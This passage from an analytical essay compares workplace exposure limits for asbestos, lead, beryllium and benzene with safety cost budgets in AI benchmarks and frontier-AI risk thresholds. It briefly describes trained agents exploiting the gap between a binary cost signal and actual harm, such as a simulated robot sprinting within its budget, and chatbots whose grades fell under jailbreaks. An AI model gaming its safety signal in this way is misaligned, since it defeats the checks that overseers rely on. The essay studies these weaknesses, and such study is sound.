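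Better data on long careers already existed. A 1935 study of asbestos textile workers had found changes on the chest X-rays of 87 percent of those with more than 15 years in the industry. But short service was again a problem in a Second World War survey of four naval shipyards, where the great majority of the men examined had less than five years' exposure. The survey found three cases of asbestosis among men who insulated pipes. All three had worked above 5 mppcf, so the researchers judged the job safe below that level.

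Lung cancer and mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the lungs or abdomen, take even longer to appear, usually more than 20 years after a worker's first contact with asbestos. By the 1960s the excess of these cancers was unmistakable. In one group of 632 American insulation workers, 45 had died of lung cancer, when 6.6 such deaths were expected.

ACGIH kept its asbestos limit at 5 million particles per cubic foot until at least 1968. Stokinger had suggested in 1956 that limits for carcinogens should include a safety factor of 100 to 500, but Lemen and Landrigan write that he later disregarded the evidence that asbestos was a carcinogen. Egilman and Reinert, in *The Origin and Development of the Asbestos Threshold Limit Value*, argue that people knew the limit was inadequate when ACGIH first proposed it. They date its replacement to 1971, while Lemen and Landrigan date it to 1968. ACGIH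 may have announced the change in 1968 and adopted it in 1971.

The 1968 recommendation was the first to offer a fibre count as well as a dust count. It gave 2 mppcf of dust and 12 fibres per cubic centimetre as alternative limits. Since 2 mppcf is about 71 particles per cubic centimetre, treating the limits as equal implies that roughly one particle in six is a fibre. The share might be far lower in a cement works, where much of the dust is cement, than in a mill that spins asbestos yarn. Two factories with the same dust count could therefore expose their workers to very different amounts of asbestos.

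Counting fibres fixed that problem but introduced a smaller one, because the count leaves out short fibres and very thin ones. Under the usual rules, an analyst with a light microscope counts a fibre if it is longer than 5 micrometres, thinner than 3 micrometres, and more than three times as long as it is wide. Lemen and Landrigan quote an estimate that a million of the finest strands of chrysotile, the most common type of asbestos, would fit side by side in an inch. Each would be about 0.025 micrometres wide, roughly a twentieth of the wavelength of green light and too thin to see with an ordinary light microscope. The count is therefore an index of asbestos in the air, and it works well only where the ratio of visible to invisible fibres is steady.

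The European Union has begun to deal with this. Directive 2023/2668 lowers the limit to 0.01 fibres/cm³ and requires laboratories to switch to electron microscopes by the end of 2029. Countries may then either count the thinnest fibres or leave them out and apply a limit of 0.002 fibres/cm³.

Whether past asbestos exposures in Denmark count as within the limit depends on which year's limit is used. In *Historical Asbestos Measurements in Denmark*, Fonseca, Jørgensen and colleagues (2022) gathered 9,236 measurements from 1971 to 1997, of which 5,869 had enough detail to analyse. Most samples from 1971 to 1980 met the limit then in force, 2 fibres/cm³. But over the whole period, every exposure of a worker without a respirator exceeded 0.1 fibres/cm³, the limit in force when the paper was written.

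Fonseca and colleagues also cite an estimate that 10 fibre-years of exposure bring a 1 percent lifetime risk of asbestosis. A Danish worker at the old limit would have reached that dose in five years, while at 0.1 it would take a century. The comparison with today's limit is a little rough, because the factory samples lasted between 6 and 165 minutes and the limit is an eight-hour average. Nearly nine in ten of the usable measurements came from factories that made asbestos products, so builders, who often had higher exposures, are poorly represented.

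From 1980 onwards, exposures averaged a seventh of their earlier level, which Fonseca and colleagues attribute to ventilation in the cement factories and stricter enforcement.

### Lead in the air and in the blood

The Danish records also show that what an air sample measures around a worker may be quite different from what enters the body. While workers stripped insulation from pipes in a hospital boiler room, the air outside their masks held up to 4.1 fibres/cm³ and the air inside held less than 0.06.

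Air measurements usually underestimate how much lead workers absorb. Lead dust settles on hands, food and cigarettes, and workers swallow it, so a worker in fairly clean air can still absorb a great deal. A blood test detects lead from every route. Roach and Rappaport found a study in which 21 of 143 people working at 93 percent of ACGIH's 1976 limit for lead in air had adverse effects.

OSHA's 1978 lead standard therefore used both measures. It cut the air limit from 200 to 50 micrograms per cubic metre (µg/m³) and required employers to test workers' blood. If a worker's blood lead level was too high, the employer had to move them away from lead without loss of pay.

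| Date | Rule | Air limit (µg/m³) | Blood lead (µg per decilitre) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1971 | OSHA | 200 | None |
| 1978 | OSHA | 50 | Removal at 60, or at an average of 50 |
| 1998 | European Union | 150 | Limit of 70 |
| 2024 | European Union | 30 | Limit of 15, with 30 allowed until the end of 2028 |
| 2025 | California | 10 | Removal at 30 |

The older rules set their blood lead limits when doctors worried mainly about outright lead poisoning, which causes anaemia, stomach pain and nerve damage. Later studies linked much lower levels to raised blood pressure and poorer kidney function in adults. The IQ losses that Lanphear reported in children also matter at work, because lead passes from a pregnant woman to the fetus. A worker with a blood level of 45 could stay at work under the 1978 rule but would be at three times the new European limit.

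These findings led to lower targets for lead in both blood and air, since a lower blood target is hard to reach without cleaner air. California cut its air limit to a fifth of the federal one and lowered its action level from 30 to 2 µg/m³. Both measures are still useful because a blood test reveals a problem only after a worker has absorbed the lead, while an air sample can reveal it earlier but misses whatever the worker swallows.

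### Beryllium and the taxi ride

Beryllium, a light metal that the American nuclear weapons programme used in large amounts, had one of the longest-lasting exposure limits. In the late 1940s, workers were falling ill and some had died, so Merril Eisenbud, an industrial hygienist at the US Atomic Energy Commission, needed a limit quickly. He later recalled that he and a physician, Willard Machle, settled on one during a taxi ride.

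The people who set the beryllium limit had no useful dose–response data, so they reasoned by analogy with toxic heavy metals, whose limits were around 100 µg/m³. A beryllium atom weighs roughly a twentieth as much as an atom of those metals, so the same number of atoms would weigh about 5 µg per cubic metre. They lowered that to 2 µg/m³ for safety.

| Date | Body | Eight-hour limit (µg/m³) |
|---|---|---|
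| 1949 | Atomic Energy Commission | 2 |
| 1959 | ACGIH | 2 |
| 1971 | OSHA | 2 |
| 2009 | ACGIH | 0.05 |
| 2017 | OSHA | 0.2, with 2 allowed over 15 minutes |

The guessed limit helped to prevent the acute lung disease that had killed workers in the early plants. Exposures there had often been hundreds of times higher, and the disease almost disappeared once employers reduced exposure. But beryllium also causes a slower illness, chronic beryllium disease, for which the analogy with heavy metals was wrong. Beryllium sensitises some people's immune systems, which can then scar their lungs. Genes strongly affect the risk, so an average worker's tolerance is a poor guide to what is safe for others.

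Early evidence suggested that the beryllium limit did not protect all workers. In the literature behind ACGIH's 1976 limit, Roach and Rappaport found data on 372 people who had worked with beryllium at or below 2 µg/m³, of whom 93 (25%) had adverse effects. From the late 1980s, a blood test could detect sensitisation before symptoms appeared, and surveys using it repeatedly found sensitised workers in plants that largely met the limit.

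In 2017, OSHA cut the beryllium limit tenfold, to 0.2 µg/m³, 68 years after the Atomic Energy Commission had adopted the old limit. The new rule requires employers to offer at-risk workers the blood test for beryllium sensitization. OSHA accepted that a significant risk remained at 0.2 µg/m³ but concluded that many workplaces could not reliably keep exposure below that level.

### Limits that survived a review

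Some limits held up better, at least for a time. Roach and Rappaport found five limits consistent with the sources cited for them, and by 1990 ACGIH had lowered all but two of these, the limits for cyanogen (a toxic gas) and sulfuric acid. The evidence for both was thin. Five volunteers noticed nothing at 8 ppm of cyanogen, compared with a limit of 10 ppm, and 15 people could not detect sulfuric acid mist at up to half its limit.

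The three limits that ACGIH did lower were for asbestos, ethylene oxide and vinyl chloride. In the study cited for asbestos, 22 men exposed to an average of 3.5 fibres/cm³ had none of the crackling in the lungs that is an early sign of asbestosis. For vinyl chloride, six volunteers had spent a working day at 59 ppm without ill effects, when the limit was 200 ppm. The limits agreed with these studies, but neither listening to lungs nor a day in a test chamber rules out a future cancer, such as the rare liver cancer that vinyl chloride causes.

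OSHA has also declined to tighten a limit. Cotton dust causes byssinosis, a disabling lung disease, and in 1985 OSHA considered whether mills that process cottonseed needed lower limits. According to a U.S. Department of Justice brief, it found "not sufficient evidence of significant risk" that lower limits could substantially reduce. All the medical experts agreed that the dust had some biological effect, and they recommended health checks, partly to collect the missing evidence. OSHA's finding therefore shows that nobody had demonstrated a large risk, but not that the limit was safe.

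Such judgements can become outdated, as happened with the 10 ppm benzene limit, which NIOSH left in place in 1974 and Stevens called reasonable in 1980. Outright relaxations seem to be rare, and OSHA's 1989 revision included only one. But committees have less reason to revisit a limit that nobody complains about, so the published record probably overstates how often limits prove too high.

### Four kinds of failure

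The four substances can be sorted by what was wrong with the proxy, although most of them had more than one fault.

| Fault | Clearest example | Correction |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong number | Beryllium at 2 µg/m³ | A tenfold cut |
| Wrong quantity | Asbestos counted as dust, lead measured only in air | Fibre counts, blood tests |
| Wrong endpoint | Benzene limits aimed at blood disorders | Limits aimed at leukaemia, then at chromosome damage |
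| Wrong population | An asbestos limit for whole careers, based on workers with a few years' service | Studies that followed workers for decades |

Beryllium and benzene also belong in the last row. The beryllium limit ignored people whose immune systems react to tiny amounts, and the API observed that some workers exposed to benzene fell ill while others near them stayed well. Limits for workers also don't cover people outside the workplace. Of the first 33 mesothelioma patients described near South African asbestos mines, 18 had been born in the area, and several had never worked in a mine.

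Most of the revisions only lowered the limit. ACGIH's benzene limit fell 5,000-fold between 1946 and 2025, yet an inspector still measures the average concentration over a shift. Denmark likewise lowered its asbestos limit from 2 to 0.1 fibres/cm³, and recent revisions cut the air limits for lead, without changing what is measured. The measured quantity did change when asbestos committees switched from dust to fibres and when OSHA added blood tests for lead, and it will change again when European laboratories adopt electron microscopes. The beryllium rule both lowered the limit and added a test for sensitisation.

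The distinction matters because lowering a limit can correct some faults but not others. If the same exposure causes two diseases, a limit aimed at the wrong one will still protect against the other once it is low enough, so benzene regulators could keep measuring benzene. A lower limit on the dust count would not necessarily protect asbestos workers, because the owner of an asbestos cement factory could meet it by controlling the cement dust and leaving the fibres in the air.

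## How far does the exposure-limit record carry over to AI benchmarks?

No study cited so far compares exposure limits with AI safety benchmarks, so the parallels drawn here are inferences from how the two kinds of rule work. The facts about each come from the sources named. The table pairs each workplace rule with its closest counterpart in AI benchmarks.

| Workplace rule | Nearest counterpart | Where the match is loose |
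|---|---|---|
| Eight-hour average | Budget on the expected total cost | The workplace limit applies to every shift, the budget to the average of many episodes |
| Short-term limit | Tail-risk constraint, such as a cap on CVaR | The short-term limit caps the worst 15 minutes of a shift, CVaR the worst episodes |
| Ceiling | Per-state constraint | Employers often check a ceiling against a 15-minute average |
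| Limits close to what industry had achieved | Speed cut-offs at half of what an agent achieved | Factories had achieved low exposures, the robots high speeds |

The mismatch matters most when a limit applies to an average. The Code of Federal Regulations applies the eight-hour limit to "any 8-hour work shift", so low exposure on one day can't offset high exposure on another, whereas a budget on expected cost lets a good episode offset a bad one. Moghimi and Ávila Pires (2026), in *Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization*, trained two versions of an agent to drive a wheeled robot between goals in Safety-Gymnasium. The version that limited average cost came out slightly below the budget on average, but it often exceeded the budget in single episodes, sometimes by a factor of more than two. The other version, which is closer to a limit on every shift, penalised only the part of an episode's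 cost above the budget. Its expected excess was almost zero, and it lost relatively little reward.

*SB-TRPO* (2025) uses a budget of zero for the methods it compares, which is the nearest thing to a ceiling in recent experiments. A binary cost is never negative, so an average of zero allows no violations.

As for the last row, Roach and Rappaport inferred that many TLVs followed the concentrations factories had already achieved. The 50 percent speed rule, which *Proactive Constrained Policy Optimization with Preemptive Penalty* (2025) repeats, is based on the top speed of a robot trained without any constraint. Neither the concentrations nor the top speed measures harm, but the concentrations at least reflect some effort to control the hazard.

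### Haber's rule

An eight-hour average treats two exposures as equal if concentration multiplied by time is the same. Toxicologists call this assumption Haber's rule, after Fritz Haber, a German chemist who directed research on poison gas in the First World War:

C × T = k

In Haber's law, C × T = k, C is the concentration of a gas, T is the exposure time, and k is a constant for a given gas and effect. If 10 minutes at 100 milligrams per cubic metre (mg/m³) causes a certain injury, then 20 minutes at 50 mg/m³ or 100 minutes at 10 mg/m³ should cause it too, because each product is 1,000. *Some Notes on the History of Haber's Law* (Witschi, 1999) reports that the equation later served as a scientific basis for exposure limits.

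Witschi also reprints experiments on cats that Haber's colleague Ferdinand Flury published in 1921. The table shows seven of Flury's eleven exposures to phosgene, a gas that damages the lungs. The fourth column, added here, gives the minutes of exposure above an invented threshold of 10 mg/m³.

| Concentration (mg/m³) | Minutes | C × T | Minutes above 10 mg/m³ | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 3 | 1,500 | 3 | Died |
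| 25 | 60 | 1,500 | 60 | Died after a day |
| 500 | 2 | 1,000 | 2 | Died after nine days |
| 100 | 5 | 500 | 5 | Died after a day |
| 20 | 25 | 500 | 25 | Survived, sick |
| 500 | 1 | 500 | 1 | Survived |
| 75 | 5 | 375 | 5 | Survived |

Of the eleven exposures, all those where concentration times minutes came to 750 or more were fatal, and none below 500 were. At exactly 500, one exposure was fatal and two were not. Minutes alone predict death much less well. Two minutes at 500 mg/m³ killed and 25 minutes at 20 mg/m³ did not, so no limit on minutes alone could separate the fatal exposures from the rest.

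A sum of binary costs works like a count of the time spent above an exposure limit. It is cruder than Haber's rule because it leaves out the concentration.

Haber's rule itself fails for some gases. Cats died after 2 minutes at 500 mg/m³ of hydrogen cyanide, a product of 1,000, but survived 40 minutes at 150, a product of 6,000. Flury's explanation was that the body can detoxify small amounts as they arrive, so he subtracted a constant e:

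(C − e) × T = k

He considered this good enough for most purposes but unsatisfactory in theory, because it implies that every concentration below e is harmless. Some of the graded costs in CRAX have the same form. The height cost, for example, is zero below the limit and grows as the robot rises above it.

*Concentration-time mortality response relationship of irritant and systemically acting vapours and gases* reanalyses older experiments with industrial chemicals. It finds that concentration multiplied by exposure time (C × T) does not always predict deaths well, but that Cⁿ × T often does, with n different from 1. If n is 2, doubling the concentration produces the same effect in a quarter of the time. A binary cost is equivalent to setting n to 0 above the threshold, since any concentration to the power 0 is 1. For the delivery robot, n would be about 2, because its collision energy rises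 with the square of its speed.

The right formula can also depend on the injury. According to Witschi, ozone followed Haber's rule when researchers measured protein in the lungs, but not when they measured cell renewal in the airways. In *Deviations from Haber's Law for Multiple Measures of Acute Lung Injury* (2010), Hoyle, Chang and colleagues exposed mice to the same 100 ppm-hours of chlorine in different combinations of concentration and time, and several measures of injury departed from the rule.

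For one potent carcinogen, a dye called butter yellow, the rule roughly held. Rats developed liver tumours after a total of about 1,000 milligrams, whether they received it over 34 days or 350. When the dose was spread over 700 days, about 700 milligrams was enough, so a limit on the total would have been slightly too lenient for slow exposure.

Some benchmark costs may already follow Haber's rule. *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (2026) describes the cost of danger zones in Safety-Gymnasium's Goal tasks as proportional to how far inside the robot is, rather than binary. Adding up such a cost gives depth multiplied by time.

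### Several hazards at once

Workers often breathe more than one substance. For mixtures, the Code of Federal Regulations divides each concentration by its own limit and adds the results, which must not exceed 1:

C₁/L₁ + C₂/L₂ + … + Cₙ/Lₙ ≤ 1

In its example, a worker breathes 500 ppm of a substance with a limit of 1,000 ppm, 45 ppm of a second with a limit of 200 ppm, and 40 ppm of a third with a limit of 200 ppm. The sum is 0.500 + 0.225 + 0.200 = 0.925, so the exposure is acceptable. If the 40 ppm rose to 60, the sum would be 1.025 and the mixture would break the rule, even though each substance was well within its own limit.

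Safety Gym's experiments combine all hazards into one cost with one budget, but some recent papers treat hazards separately. *Reachability-Aware Diffusion Policy Optimization* (2026) describes an extension with a separate budget and penalty weight for each constraint. *Beyond Hard Constraints* (2026) tracks how much of each budget an agent has left, for example when a robot must avoid collisions and keep its battery charged.

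To compare the three approaches with invented numbers, suppose a designer allows 25 steps in danger zones, 5 contacts with vases and 1 contact with a person per episode. Assume also that no two violations fall on the same step.

| Average per episode | One budget of 25 | Separate budgets | Mixture rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 in zones, 0 vases, 0 people | Pass (20) | Pass | Pass (0.8) |
| 12 in zones, 2 vases, 0.4 people | Pass (14.4) | Pass | Fail (1.28) |
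| 0 in zones, 20 vases, 4 people | Pass (24) | Fail | Fail (8) |

A robot that hits four people per episode passes under the single budget, because contact with a person counts no more than a step in a danger zone. The robot fails under separate budgets, but these let an agent use up every allowance at once. Under the mixture rule, the allowances are shared and the limits determine how much each event counts, so one contact with a person uses as much of the total as 25 steps in a danger zone.

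The exchange rates are only as sound as the limits they come from, and ACGIH set its limits to prevent harms as different as irritation and poisoning. The sum is also valid only if harms add up, so it is too lenient if one hazard makes another worse, as Stokinger thought smoking did with asbestos. For a robot, the mixture rule would improve on the single budget only if someone had a reason for choosing 25, 5 and 1.

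### The four faults in benchmarks

Each of the four faults found in exposure limits has a likely counterpart in AI safety tests.

| Fault | Workplace example | Benchmark example |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong number | Beryllium at 2 µg/m³ | On CRAX's easiest height task, an agent that ignores cost still meets the budget of 25 |
| Wrong quantity | Asbestos counted as dust | The speed tasks count steps above the limit, not how fast the robot goes |
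| Wrong endpoint | Benzene limits aimed at blood disorders | Perspective API detects rudeness and misses polite but dangerous answers |
| Wrong population | A limit for whole careers, from workers with a few years' service | Chatbot grades on ordinary prompts, which fell for 35 of 39 systems when users tried jailbreaks |

The comparison between exposure limits and AI benchmarks is weakest when the problem is a threshold set at the wrong number. Research eventually showed that exposure to beryllium at 2 µg/m³ made workers ill, whereas a budget of 25 on the height task is too loose only in that it does not constrain the agent.

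Lowering the threshold helps less with the other three faults. A delivery robot with a budget of 5 instead of 25 would still make its five sprints at top speed. Only a budget of zero would stop them. A lower benzene limit also guards against leukaemia, but a stricter rudeness cut-off removes more harmless text and still lets through a polite guide to committing fraud.

### An agent searches for what the signal leaves free

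Employers do aim at exposure limits. Paustenbach and colleagues report that major American companies usually lowered concentrations to match the changes they expected in TLVs or PELs. But an employer cannot try millions of ways of running a plant, and lawsuits, sick workers and a hygienist's advice are all reasons to do better than the limit requires. In CRAX, Tomilin and colleagues train each agent for 500 million steps, and the cost signal is the agent's only incentive to be safe. Nobody has measured how hard employers search for loopholes, so how much they differ from trained agents in this respect is a matter of judgement.

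The old US standard for ozone in outdoor air allowed an average of one day a year above 0.12 ppm. In 1997 the Environmental Protection Agency replaced this count with a rule that uses the concentrations themselves. It objected that the count gave equal weight to days slightly above the limit and days far above it, which is also the main objection to a binary cost.

Yet the agency's analyses suggested that the two kinds of rule would protect health about equally well, and that the level of the standard mattered more than its form. At 0.08 ppm, an estimated 180,000 children in nine cities would have moderate losses of lung function if the rule used the third-highest reading of the year, and 220,000 if it used the fifth-highest. At 0.09 ppm, the estimate was 250,000 with the third-highest reading.

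A likely explanation is that the weather doesn't depend on how an agency counts days over the limit. Places with many such days also tend to have the worst ones, so a crude count is a fair guide to severity. Training can break that connection, because an agent can earn more reward through more extreme behaviour that doesn't add to the count, as the delivery robot did by sprinting. The form of the rule should therefore matter more for a benchmark than it did for ozone, at least where extreme behaviour earns more reward. In the Safety-Gymnasium speed tasks it earned little extra reward, and some agents left most of their budget unused.

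### Quick reruns and slow revisions

Asbestos cancers took decades to appear, and revising a limit could take decades more. A benchmark's designers can act much faster. *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* reports training times of about 5 to 6.5 hours per million steps on two speed tasks, and CRAX is even faster. Moghimi and Ávila Pires avoid retraining by giving the agent its budget as an input. They can then change the budget and see how much reward each increase brings.

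But researchers have rarely used this freedom to question the standard numbers. *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration* (2026) keeps the binary speed cost, the Safety-Gymnasium speed limits and the budget of 25, citing an earlier paper's recommendation for the budget. OSHA's limits survived because the law made them hard to change, while researchers probably keep the benchmark numbers so that they can compare new results with old ones.

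Some researchers keep the threshold but change the signal. *V-OCBF* (2025) copies the official speed limits to four decimal places but replaces the 0-or-1 signal with the difference between the limit and the robot's speed, so its method can distinguish a robot just over the limit from one at twice the limit.

Researchers can rerun a benchmark within a day to see how agents respond to a new budget, but the rerun can't show whether anyone would be hurt.

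### Comparing algorithms or protecting people

ACGIH said its limits would protect nearly all workers, but Safety Gym's designers made no such promise. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019) presents the benchmark as a way to measure progress and compare algorithms. Ray and colleagues write that its scenes are inspired by practical safety problems but are "not exact simulations" of them. Tomilin and colleagues wanted tasks that current methods could neither solve immediately nor fail completely.

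The history of TLVs shows that people may use an exposure limit for purposes it was not meant for. According to Paustenbach and colleagues, regulators applied TLVs to outdoor air and emergency evacuations, often knowing that this was improper.

Something similar may be starting with the robots. *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* says that the speed tasks simulate limits critical for preventing "mechanical instability". The Safety-Gymnasium developers set each limit by halving the robot's top speed, without testing where the robot became unstable. This is a small exaggeration in a research paper, but a company could make the same claim about a product.

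The difference in purpose is smaller for chatbot benchmarks. MLCommons grades working systems, and a buyer may well take "Good" to mean that a chatbot is safe enough to use. Criticism of exposure limits for following what industry could achieve therefore applies more directly to those grades than to Safety Gym's budget.

### Where evidence of harm comes from

Paustenbach and colleagues quote the hygienist Anna Baetjer on the work of Alice Hamilton, who investigated American factories early in the twentieth century. Hamilton had no air samples or exposure limits, but workers' illnesses and deaths were enough to prove that exposures were harmful. Later researchers could check a limit the same way, by counting the sick among people exposed below it.

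Nobody falls ill in a simulator, so the cost signal is both the rule and the only record of harm. If the designers leave hitting a vase out of that signal, nothing else in the data will reveal the mistake, no matter how many times the simulation is rerun. Evidence that the rule is wrong would have to come from outside, such as measurements of how hard a real robot hits a dummy. For chatbots, it could come from what happens to users, though an injury would be harder to trace to a conversation than to a factory's air.

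### Which lessons survive

The lesson about measuring the wrong quantity carries over to AI benchmarks and probably matters more there, because a trained agent will tend to exploit any gap between the measured quantity and the harm whenever that earns more reward, even if no one intends it.

Recording where a number came from also remains useful. Roach and Rappaport could test ACGIH's limits only because the committee had published its sources. The 50 percent speed rule's developers documented it, so readers can tell that it has nothing to do with injury, but nobody can check the unexplained budget of 25 in the same way.

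The downward trend in workplace exposure limits does not carry over to AI benchmarks. Benzene's recommended limit fell because studies kept finding harm at lower doses. No such studies exist for simulated robots, so benzene's history is not a reason to cut the threshold from 25 to 5.

The lesson about long delays applies to some benchmarks more than others. A simulated collision happens at once, so a robot benchmark has no equivalent of a cancer that takes 20 years to appear, but chatbots might cause harm that is similarly delayed. A test that grades one answer to one prompt would miss any harm that builds up over months of conversation, just as a survey of workers in their first year would miss the cancer.

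## When is a sharp line the better choice, and what would a graded one need?

Sharp lines cause many of the problems described so far, but a graded measure of harm requires someone to decide how harm grows with exposure and how much worse one kind of harm is than another. A designer who uses a yes-or-no measure can skip both decisions, which is sometimes sensible.

### Where harm levels off

Ray and colleagues make the saturation argument by comparing constraints with multi-objective reinforcement learning, which looks for good trade-offs among several goals. They prefer constraints because a budget marks the point below which extra safety stops mattering, and the multi-objective approach has no standard equivalent.

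The argument for a sharp line fits some hazards well. If a robot arm presses on a worker's forearm too lightly to hurt, making it press even more lightly achieves very little. The argument fits benzene poorly, because researchers have kept finding effects at lower doses.

Even where harm does level off, that is a reason to set a budget for the total, but not to score each step as 0 or 1. A designer could penalize the delivery robot by v² − 4 for each step above 2 m/s and ignore any total below 100.

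### Labels that people can give

Sometimes only a person can judge what is unsafe. In *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL*, Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri (2024) give the example of a self-driving car, where it is hard to write a formula that covers every aggressive lane change and risky overtake. They train a cost function on human or automated feedback and require yes-or-no labels, citing earlier research that found people less consistent when they had to give numbers.

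Chirra and colleagues have an evaluator watch a whole episode and then label short segments of it. The evaluator labels a segment unsafe if the agent enters an unsafe state at any point in it. They considered letting evaluators count the unsafe states or use their own judgement, but expected both to produce less consistent labels.

The program gives every state the label of its segment, so a safe state gets the wrong label whenever it shares a segment with an unsafe one. The learned cost is 1 for any state that appears more often in unsafe segments than in safe ones. If a harmless stretch of road appears in six unsafe segments and four safe ones, the car learns to avoid it. With enough labels, the only errors are safe states marked as unsafe. An agent that keeps the learned cost within budget therefore keeps the true cost within budget too, though it is somewhat more cautious than it needs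 to be.

The labels don't record severity, so a segment in which the car clips a traffic cone counts the same as one in which it hits a cyclist. That may be acceptable when the alternative is unreliable numbers. But the argument doesn't apply to most of the robot benchmarks, where a program computes the cost. The simulator already tracks the robot's speed at every step, so recording how far it exceeds the limit is as easy as recording a 1.

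### Lines that outsiders can check

With a sharp limit, an inspector who measures 3 ppm of benzene can act without settling how benzene causes leukaemia. Setting the limit in advance also makes it harder for a company to decide, after seeing the results, that the risk is acceptable. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, make this point about limits on estimated risk, but warn that such limits give companies a reason to produce low estimates.

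In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) propose common thresholds for AI companies, including one for cyberattacks. The test is a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network, and a model crosses the lowest threshold if its rate of completing all 32 steps is distinguishable from zero. They chose this yes-or-no line partly because a line at, say, 5 percent would require someone to justify that number. They also argue that completing the attack at all marked a real change, because no model had done it before 2026. Of two models released in April 2026, GPT-5.5 completed the attack in 2 of 10 attempts, and Claude Mythos Preview completed it in 3 of 10 at first and 6 of 10 in a later evaluation.

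Whether a model appears to cross the proposed line depends partly on the test's text allowance and the number of attempts. Models succeed more often when they can process more text, so Anterola and colleagues fix the allowance at 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write. A model with a true success rate of 5 percent would fail all ten attempts about 60 percent of the time and appear to be below the line.

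Anterola and colleagues require the lower end of a confidence interval to be above zero, to avoid relying on one lucky run. But with the method they specify, the lower end is above zero after any success, so a single completed attack would still trigger the rule.

The events of April 2026 support having some kind of line. OpenAI had a formal cyber threshold, and when GPT-5.5 crossed it, the company added safeguards and published the results. Anthropic had no such threshold, so Mythos Preview's higher score triggered nothing in its formal policy. A company can take precautions without a threshold, but outsiders then have no agreed standard to check them against. Anterola and colleagues point out that even with an agreed standard, somebody needs the power to demand audits and penalise failures, and nobody has that power for a threshold shared across companies.

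### One fracture or 300 bumps

Suppose a warehouse robot can do a year's work in two ways. If it drives slowly through a crowded aisle, it lightly bumps people 300 times. If it drives fast along another route, it causes no light bumps but breaks one person's leg. Each light bump counts as 1 unit of harm.

| Cost of a broken leg | Slow route | Fast route | Route with the lower cost |
|---|---|---|---|
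| 1, as with a yes-or-no cost | 300 | 1 | Fast |
| 200 | 300 | 200 | Fast |
| 400 | 300 | 400 | Slow |

With a graded penalty, the robot takes the slow route only if a broken leg counts as more than 300 bumps, and no experiment can establish the right number. Even with a higher weight, enough bumps would outweigh a broken leg. At 400, for example, the robot would break someone's leg rather than bump people 500 times.

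This doesn't support a sharp line, because the yes-or-no penalty leads to the worst trade in the table. It too assigns a weight to a broken leg, which is 1. Adding a budget doesn't help, since the fast route uses only one unit of it. A designer has to give broken legs a separate limit of zero to rule out the trade.

In practice, "zero" usually means a very small probability. Under American aviation rules, which Koessler and colleagues cite, failures that would prevent continued safe flight should occur no more than once in a billion flight-hours.

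Other industries use two lines. British nuclear regulators consider a yearly risk of death to a member of the public unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. Under a common British principle, operators whose risk falls between such lines must keep reducing it until the cost of going further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. A benchmark could similarly reject every agent above an upper line, ignore differences below a lower one, and rank the agents in between by cost.

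### Contact limits for robots beside people

Engineers already have harm-based limits for factory robots that work beside people without a fence. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published these limits in 2016 in a technical specification, ISO/TS 15066. It limits accidental contact to the onset of pain and lists maximum forces and pressures for different parts of the body.

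The force limits also determine how fast a robot may move. As *Energy Tank-based Control Framework for Satisfying the ISO/TS 15066 Constraint* (2023) explains, the calculation treats the body part as a spring that absorbs all the energy of the collision:

½μv² = F²/2k, so v = F/√(μk)

Here v is the highest safe speed, F is the force limit and k is the stiffness of the body part. The reduced mass μ is the product of the masses of the robot and the body part, divided by their sum. The table applies this formula to values listed in *Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction through Variable Impedance Control based on ISO/TS 15066* (2023). A newton (N) is roughly the weight of 100 grams.

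| Body part | Force limit (N) | Stiffness (N/mm) | Top speed, 10 kg robot (m/s) | Top speed, 100 kg robot (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skull and forehead | 130 | 150 | 0.19 | 0.16 |
| Face | 65 | 75 | 0.14 | 0.12 |
| Chest | 140 | 25 | 0.31 | 0.17 |
| Hands and fingers | 140 | 75 | 0.68 | 0.66 |

The 10 kg robot is allowed to move five times as fast near a hand as near a face. *Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2026) notes that the force limit is often the pressure limit multiplied by the contact area, so a narrow tool has to touch more gently than a broad pad. These limits don't rise when a robot learns to run faster, unlike the limit set by Safety-Gymnasium's 50 percent rule.

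The numbers are less well supported than the method. Behrens, Pliske and colleagues (2022), in *A Statistical Model to Determine Biomechanical Limits for Physically Safe Interactions*, report that the pressure limits came from a study of 100 people. ISO considered the limits for blunt contact preliminary because they were based on estimates from older literature.

To replace the estimates, Behrens and colleagues tested 112 volunteers at 28 places on the body. For pinching, they pressed slowly until the volunteer felt slight pain. For impacts, they swung a pendulum a little faster each time until the volunteer said a blow had hurt. They then proposed limits at the 75th percentile of the pain thresholds, the same percentile ISO used for its existing pressure limits.

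Setting a limit at the 75th percentile of pain thresholds is less cautious than it sounds, because three quarters of people already feel pain at that level. The proposed limit for a blunt blow to the temple is 90 N, but the average volunteer felt pain at 72 N. ACGIH, by contrast, said its exposure limits would protect nearly all workers.

The pain was slight, however, and the tests injured nobody. Early studies suggest that bruising or swelling begins at about three times the force that first causes pain. Behrens and colleagues therefore ask whether pain is too strict a limit, since it makes robots slow. Han, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Assessment of Pain Onset and Maximum Bearable Pain Thresholds*, had the same concern, so they tested 40 young men to find both the point at which pain began and the most pain they could bear.

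Researchers also disagree about the measurements. Behrens and colleagues tested 11 people with the same kind of equipment as the 100-person study. They found a 90th-percentile pain threshold for the abdomen of 49 N per square centimetre, while the earlier study had reported 335. The sample was small, but a sevenfold gap is hard to explain by chance alone.

Even when the limits are agreed, engineers have to decide which one applies. People can tolerate more force from a knock than from a squeeze, and force limits for blunt impacts averaged 1.8 times those for pinching in the data from Behrens and colleagues. *ISO/TS 15066* (2022), a paper about the wording of the specification, describes a robot that briefly traps part of someone's body and then pulls back. This is an impact under one definition because it is short, but a squeeze under another because the person could not move away.

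In 2025, ISO moved most of the specification's requirements into its main standard for industrial robot applications. It put the contact limits in an "informative" annex, which gives guidance but sets no requirements of its own (ISO, 2025). The standard no longer uses the term "collaborative robot", because engineers can establish only that a particular application is safe, not that a robot is safe in every use. For example, a robot carrying a hot metal bolt poses a different risk from one carrying a box of paper tissues.

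### From a pain curve to a cost

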